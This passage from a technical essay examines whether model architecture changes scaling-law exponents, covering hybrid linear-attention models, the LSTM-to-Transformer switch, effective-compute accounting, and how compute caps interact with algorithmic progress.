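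Commercial developers adopted the same mixture. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next alternates Gated DeltaNet with full attention, according to the software project vLLM (2025). Alibaba Cloud reports that it beats the older Qwen3-32B on most benchmarks with a tenth of the active parameters. Qwen3-Next is also a sparse mixture of experts, so the improvement can't be credited to the hybrid layers alone. The Qwen team kept the hybrid design from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8, according to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026). Kimi Linear, from another Chinese developer, uses a linear-time method related to Gated DeltaNet in three-quarters of its layers and attention in the rest.

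Linear-time attention has therefore succeeded mostly when combined with full attention, which the Performer was designed to replace. The newer layers also differ from the Performer's, so its poor results in 2022 are weak evidence about them.

### Olmo Hybrid: matched training at seven sizes

Merrill and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, ran the most careful of these comparisons. They trained a Transformer, a pure Gated DeltaNet model and a hybrid with three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. They tested each design at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and five data budgets, from 10 to 160 tokens per parameter. The data, optimiser settings and evaluation were the same throughout. They trained each size in one long run, lowering the learning rate to zero at each budget and recording the loss before continuing.

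They fitted the 35 results for each design with the Chinchilla formula, for N parameters, D tokens and irreducible loss E:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The fitted exponents and their 95% intervals were

Transformer: α = 0.25 (0.14 to 0.34), β = 0.21 (0.15 to 0.30)

hybrid: α = 0.23 (0.15 to 0.27), β = 0.22 (0.18 to 0.27)

The exponents are statistically indistinguishable, as the weak reading predicts. But the intervals are wide enough to allow differences that would matter over a large range of compute, so the result does not show that the exponents are equal.

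To compare the coefficients more precisely, Merrill and colleagues fixed both exponents at 0.22 for every design and refitted the rest. The data coefficient B was then 83.7 for the hybrid (80.2 to 87.1) and 94.9 for the Transformer (88.7 to 102.0). Suppose the other terms are equal. Both designs reach the same loss when

83.7 / D_hybrid^0.22 = 94.9 / D_Transformer^0.22,

which gives

D_Transformer / D_hybrid = (94.9 / 83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8.

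A coefficient only 12% lower therefore means that the hybrid needs about 1.8 times fewer tokens.

In the same fit, however, the Transformer has a slightly lower irreducible loss (1.57 against 1.60), which offsets part of the hybrid's saving. With all fitted terms included, the hybrid's advantage at 7 billion parameters is about 1.4 times over a Transformer trained on 140 billion tokens, and almost nothing over one trained on 6 trillion. The intervals for the irreducible loss overlap, so this offset may not be real.

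The full-size models suggest that the fit underestimates the hybrid's advantage in long training runs. Merrill and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid on about 6 trillion tokens and compared it with Olmo 3, a Transformer of nearly the same size. The hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, which means the Transformer needed about 1.5 times as many. It matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer tokens. The two runs differed in a few minor training settings, so this comparison isolates the effect of architecture slightly less well than the one between the smaller models.

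As in the 2022 comparison, the better pre-trained model was not better at everything after fine-tuning. After similar further training to follow instructions, the hybrid scored 4.5 points higher on MMLU but 13.4 points lower on problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition.

Merrill and colleagues also project that the hybrid's saving in tokens grows with model size, from 1.3 times at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 times at 70 billion. That growth would contradict the weak reading, but the evidence for it is poor. The projection uses the fit with free exponents, and the differences between those exponents are not established. The 95% interval at 70 billion parameters runs from 0.71 to 5.81. The projection also holds the target loss fixed as models grow. A 70-billion-parameter Transformer needs only 9 billion tokens to reach that loss, so the 1.9 figure describes a training run far shorter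 than any developer would choose for such a model.

The results for the smaller models are another reason to be cautious about extrapolation. A hybrid with Mamba-2, a different linear-time layer, did better than the Transformer on a set of maths, code and question-answering tests at every size up to 760 million parameters, but worse at 1 billion. Models of the same nominal size differed somewhat in parameter count, so the reversal may have several causes.

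### Why a better design might leave the exponent unchanged

Merrill and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why a better design would lower the loss curve without making it steeper. They build on a simplified model in which predicting text requires many separate skills, some much more common than others. Suppose the k-th most common skill accounts for a share of tokens proportional to k^-(α+1), and that a network learns skills in order of frequency. After it has learned the first n, the skills still missing account for a share proportional to n^-α, and the reducible loss falls at the same rate.

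If each skill takes up c parameters, a network with N parameters can learn N/c of them, so

reducible loss ∝ (N / c)^-α = c^α × N^-α.

The argument for data is similar. If a network needs T relevant tokens to learn a skill, then D tokens of text are enough to learn about (D / T)^(1/(α+1)) skills, and

reducible loss ∝ (D / T)^(-α/(α+1)).

A design that represents skills more compactly or learns them from fewer examples has a smaller c or T, respectively. This changes the scaling coefficients but not the exponents, which depend only on how quickly skills become rarer in the data, as described by α.

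The conclusion depends on the assumption that a skill's rarity is unrelated to how hard it is for a given design to represent. If rare skills were more often the ones that Transformers represent inefficiently, the average c would rise as a Transformer learned more of them, and its exponent would be worse than a hybrid's. One of the team's own experiments also fits the theory badly, because a version of Gated DeltaNet that researchers believe can represent fewer kinds of computation scaled about as well as the full version.

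### A reported change of exponent in a recommendation system

*Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Ding, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new design did change the exponent. The models, from Meta, use a person's viewing history to predict what they will watch or share. The new design, ULTRA-HSTU, replaces full attention with a sparse version whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the history. It also applies some layers only to the most recent part of the history.

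The new design is clearly more efficient, since it improved on the best result of the older design, HSTU, with about a quarter of the training compute per example. The claim about the exponent is harder to assess because the paper gives two sets of figures. The text gives an improvement of 2.08 times for training compute and 4.59 times for the compute used to make predictions, but a figure caption gives 3.09 and 3.52. Fitting power laws to the paper's listed results roughly reproduces the caption's numbers.

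Each design has only three listed results, and those for ULTRA-HSTU span only about a fivefold range of training compute. The fitted exponents are tiny, about 0.0015 for HSTU and 0.005 for ULTRA-HSTU, partly because Ding and colleagues set the irreducible loss to zero. They argue that this makes their estimate conservative, since it lowers the apparent exponent most for the model with the lower loss. That holds if both designs have the same irreducible loss, but it does not make up for having so few results.

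How they increased compute matters more. They lengthened the viewing history from 3,072 to 16,384 events and changed the number of layers at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. Changing how compute depends on length can alter the exponent by itself. Suppose two designs learn equally well from a history of length ℓ, and their loss falls as ℓ^-s. If one design's compute C grows as ℓ² and the other's as ℓ, their losses fall as C^(-s/2) and C^-s. The second exponent is twice the first, even though both designs learn equally well from the same history. The slower growth in compute is a real advantage for anyone who needs long histories, but it doesn't conflict with the Olmo result, which concerns larger models trained on more text.

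## From LSTMs to Transformers: the largest measured gain, and what forecasts should assume

Before Transformers, the standard language models were recurrent, and the LSTM was the most successful design. The switch to Transformers, which began in 2017, has the largest measured compute multiplier of any change in language-model design, and the multiplier appears to grow with compute. The switch is therefore the hardest case for both the weak and the strong reading of architecture agnosticism, and it affects how forecasters should count past progress.

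### Why LSTMs fall behind late in a passage

Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers on the same web text, in passages of 1,024 tokens, and compared models with similar numbers of parameters. The LSTMs did as well as the Transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but worse on later ones.

The LSTM's fixed-size memory, which it updates after every token, would produce this pattern. There is little to store after ten tokens, but after a thousand the LSTM has overwritten or blurred most of what came before, while a Transformer still holds a separate record of every token and can look up a name from the first line. The LSTM is also harder to train. For it to learn that a word matters 500 tokens later, the training signal has to pass back through 500 updates and tends to fade on the way, whereas attention connects the two words directly.

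A wider LSTM has a larger memory, so scale helps with the first problem. But the compute multiplier between LSTMs and Transformers must depend on the length of the text as well as on scale.

### A multiplier that grows with compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how the gap changes with compute. They have since revised the paper and changed several of its figures. They trained single-layer LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and modern Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, using the same web text and tuning the learning rate for each design. They also trained an early-style Transformer, which lacked four later improvements: to the activation function, the normalisation, the way the model encodes word order, and the learning-rate schedule. The revised fits, with a shared irreducible loss of 1.9 nats, are

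LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067

early-style Transformer: L = 1.9 + 74.9 / C^0.089

modern Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 / C^0.093

The compute multiplier between the modern Transformer and the LSTM therefore grows as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, where C is the Transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies it by about 2.4.

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4 nats. Gundlach and colleagues put the multiplier at about 77 at the compute levels of 2017. They extrapolated to 352 for 2023 budgets, around 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs. The 352 figure is for an early-style Transformer trained with the 2020 balance between model size and data, which later work found inefficient.

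The two Transformer curves are nearly parallel, with exponents of 0.089 and 0.093. The four later improvements combined cut compute by a factor of 1.33, although multiplying their separately measured savings would give 3.55. A forecaster who multiplies published gains may therefore overestimate the total. Even the small difference in exponents would increase the savings factor about 1.9 times over a millionfold increase in compute. Still, if these fits are right, the weak reading describes changes within the Transformer family fairly well but fails for the switch from LSTMs.

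### How far to trust the extrapolation

These models are very small. At 5.3 nats a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 200, and at 4.4 nats about 1 in 80. The LSTMs may not have reached 4.4 nats. By the published fit, an LSTM needs about 8 × 10^17 FLOPs to do so, but the largest one, with 20.5 million parameters and 40 training tokens for each, would have used only about 10^17 by the usual estimate. The multiplier of 29 therefore probably involves some extrapolation, and the multiplier of 352 extends the LSTM's curve by at least five orders of magnitude. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, criticised the paper's first version for a similar extrapolation.

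Small errors in the exponents change the estimate greatly over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the Transformer's and the LSTM's exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOPs fixed. Their estimate of the total efficiency gain by 2023, from all the innovations they counted, ranged from 485 to 35,860 times, around a central value of 3,360.

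The LSTMs may also have had a disadvantage in training. Two-layer LSTMs did worse than single-layer ones at every size tested, but that might change in larger models. Training cut off the LSTM's learning signal after 32 tokens, so it could not directly learn connections longer than that. Researchers have also spent years finding good settings for large Transformers, while few have studied how to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings could narrow the gap or change the slope. But their passages were only 128 tokens long, an eighth of the length in Kaplan's experiment, which favours the LSTM.

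### A recurrent design with a larger memory

If recurrence itself were the problem, newer recurrent models should have the same steep disadvantage. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) tested the xLSTM, a newer recurrent model they had helped develop. Each of the xLSTM's attention-like heads stores a table of numbers, while an old LSTM stores a single list. It can also process a whole training passage in parallel, and like a Transformer it alternates its memory layers with feed-forward layers.

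The table is still much smaller than a Transformer's memory. For heads of the same size, attention stores 2 × v × T numbers for T tokens, where v is the length of a value. An xLSTM head stores about v × k, where k is the length of a key, so the two are equal when T = k/2. If each key has 256 numbers, the table is as large as the attention memory for 128 tokens, and a Transformer reading 8,192 tokens would store 64 times as much.

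Beck and colleagues made 672 training runs, with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOPs. At a context of 8,192 tokens, xLSTM reached a lower loss than the Transformer at equal compute, across almost five orders of magnitude of compute. At 22 tokens per parameter, the scaling exponents were nearly equal, at 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.050 for the Transformer. These fits leave out the irreducible loss, so they can't be compared directly with Gundlach's. If the small difference in exponents is real, xLSTM's compute advantage shrinks by about an eighth with every tenfold increase in compute.

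The advantage comes mostly from xLSTM's lower compute needs. When both designs used their compute optimally, models of the same size reached about the same loss. But xLSTM's memory operation takes less compute than attention, especially on long texts, so the same amount of compute can train a larger model. These results are good evidence that a recurrent design can scale about as well as a Transformer, at least in average loss. Beck and colleagues did not test recall or tasks with long texts, where a fixed-size memory should do the most harm. And xLSTM differs from an old LSTM in so many ways that we can't tell from this comparison which change closed the gap.

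### What a multiplier is worth in time

Forecasters usually want to know how many years a better design saves. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the training compute of notable models grows 4.1 times a year. At that rate, the time compute growth takes to make up for a multiplier m is

years = ln(m) / ln(4.1).

| Change | Multiplier | Equivalent growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid model in place of a Transformer, 7 billion parameters | 1.5 | 3 months |
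| Any design that halves the compute needed | 2 | 6 months |
| Mixture of experts in place of a dense model, at 10^22 FLOPs | 7 | 1.4 years |
| Transformer in place of an LSTM, 2017 compute | 77 | 3.1 years |
| Transformer in place of an LSTM, 2023 compute | 352 | 4.2 years |

By this measure, most design changes are worth months of compute growth, which helps explain why architecture can look unimportant while compute budgets grow quickly. If compute only doubled each year, the multiplier of 77 would be worth more than six years of growth.

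Four years is also more than it sounds. At a multiplier of 352, a training run that cost $100 million with a Transformer would cost about $35 billion with an LSTM, which few companies would have paid. But the comparison exaggerates what the field would have lost without Transformers, because researchers probably wouldn't have kept training the same LSTM for a decade. xLSTM suggests that they could eventually have built a much better recurrent model, though its developers could borrow from the Transformer.

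### Effective compute and the choice of baseline

Many forecasts combine hardware and algorithms in a single quantity, effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. If a model trained this year needs half the compute that last year's methods would have needed, its effective compute is twice its physical compute.

If an algorithmic improvement multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every budget, forecasters can project physical compute and algorithmic efficiency separately, then multiply the two. For example, if physical compute grows by a factor of 4.1 each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3, effective compute grows by a factor of 12.3.

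When an efficiency gain depends on scale, forecasts can't treat compute growth and algorithmic progress as separate. Measured against an LSTM, the effective compute of a modern Transformer grows as C^1.39, where C is training compute. The efficiency gain therefore grows as C^0.39. This growth comes entirely from using more compute, and it stops when compute stops growing. A forecaster who recorded it as a trend in algorithms would wrongly expect it to continue even then.

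*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, gives a hypothetical example. Suppose the Transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. If developers switched to the Transformer in 2018 and invented nothing afterward, the usual method would still show a tenfold improvement in algorithms over the next seven years.

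The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers with mixture of experts, trained with more and more compute. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year. Compared with dense Transformers, it doesn't grow at all, because Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant multiplier of 2 for mixture of experts. (The newer measurements of mixture of experts, in which the multiplier grows with compute, would give some growth here too.)

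The distinction makes little difference to some forecasts. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) treats algorithmic progress as a constant multiplier on compute and notes that a change of exponent would amount to multiplying one of the model's other growth rates. That simplification works while compute keeps growing, but the distinction matters much more in a forecast where compute stalls or governments limit it.

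Scale-dependent gains are also easy to miss in small experiments. The fitted curves for the LSTM and the modern Transformer cross at around 10^13 FLOPs when extrapolated to smaller scales, and below that the LSTM would look better. The crossing point is very uncertain because the fits only use data from 10^16 FLOPs upwards, but a lab that tests ideas at small scale could reject a design that would have performed better at full scale.

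### How much past progress came from architecture

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of algorithmic progress. They collected results for 231 language models and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data grow steadily with the year of publication. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extrapolated over 2014 to 2023, this gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, while physical compute grew about a millionfold. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive, since no pair of models in their data shows a gain that large, and they warn that it ignores how the gain may depend on scale.

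Gundlach and colleagues, who date the 22,000-fold gain to 2012–2023, could reconstruct 3,360 of it from particular innovations:

- 352 from replacing LSTMs with Transformers
- 3.7 from moving to the Chinchilla balance of parameters and data
- 2.6 from everything else they counted, mainly mixture of experts

On a logarithmic scale, where multipliers add up, the switch to Transformers accounts for 72% of the total. The gain from the Chinchilla change, which is not architectural, also depends on scale. The paper's formula gives a multiplier of only 1.2 at 10^20 FLOPs, 3.7 at 2023 budgets, and about 18 at 10^24 FLOPs. At a fixed 10^16 FLOPs, all the innovations together may have improved efficiency only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law implies over a decade.

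That leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which could come from better data, better tokenizers, many small improvements or an error in the LSTM's exponent. The statistical estimate is also uncertain, since Ho and colleagues got a multiplier of 7.2 when they measured the Transformer separately, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. (Gundlach and colleagues credit them with a figure of 60, which seems to be an older result for translation that Ho and colleagues quote.) Ho and colleagues' model assumes that a Transformer lowers the reducible loss by the same percentage at every scale, so it could not have detected a difference in slope.

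Better data may explain more of the recent gains than better model designs do. A September 2026 experiment combined model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOPs, the newest data gave a multiplier of 12.0 over the oldest, while the newest recipe gave only 3.7. All the recipes were Transformers, so the experiment didn't measure the switch from LSTMs. The small scale probably favours data, because small models benefit more from careful filtering and many model improvements matter mainly because they keep very large training runs stable and affordable.

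Observations of finished models also suggest that compute accounts for most of the progress at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes a factor of nearly 5,000 to growth in compute and a factor of 7.5 to algorithmic improvements shared across the industry. However, some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, and the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000. These last two figures include the effects of proprietary techniques and model-specific innovations, so they don't measure architecture alone.

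### Limits on compute and limits on research

If many algorithmic gains depend on scale, policies that restrict training compute may work better than their designers expected. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOPs. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, so it would also restrict algorithmic research. After five years at that rate, a run at the cap would be equivalent to 2.4 × 10^26 FLOPs with today's methods. At 1.5 times a year, it would be equivalent to only 7.6 × 10^24. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use Gundlach's work for both that rate, which applies to small-scale training, and a rate of 2.5 at the frontier. Forethought concludes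 that a cap would be more restrictive than such proposals assume, which weakens the case for restricting research.

The argument is strongest for the loss in initial training. Better data could still raise capabilities under a cap, and so could reinforcement learning, in which a trained model practises on problems with checkable answers. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning also works much better at large scale, because training can only reinforce successes that a model already sometimes achieves, but says nobody has measured this properly. The Epoch AI essay notes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and suggests that better data is the likelier explanation.

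The opposite policy, letting compute grow while holding algorithms back, looks harder to sustain because scale-dependent improvements become easier to notice as training runs grow. Forethought's example is a plan called *AI 2040*, under which training runs would grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOPs by 2035 while algorithmic progress slowed. If nobody had discovered the Transformer, a badly built one might now be only a hundred times as efficient as an LSTM instead of a thousand, but researchers would still find it hard to overlook. A strict enough policy could prevent that discovery by keeping researchers from trying such designs on large computers.

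The effect of fixed compute on algorithmic progress is less clear. Past rates are one reason to expect a slowdown. Using the first version of Gundlach's figures, Forethought calculates that efficiency at a constant 10^18 FLOPs doubled about every 13 months, compared with every 7 months when compute was growing. Nearly all of the progress at fixed compute came from the Transformer, so without another invention of that size, progress would be even slower.

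But if each level of compute makes new algorithms worthwhile, the past is a poor guide to what remains undiscovered. A freeze at 10^32 FLOPs might leave researchers with many useful ideas that would have been worthless at 10^27, and progress could then be faster than the historical rate. A freeze might also push researchers to look for improvements that work at a fixed compute budget. There is no direct evidence for either possibility yet, whereas the predicted slowdown follows from measurements, though on small models.
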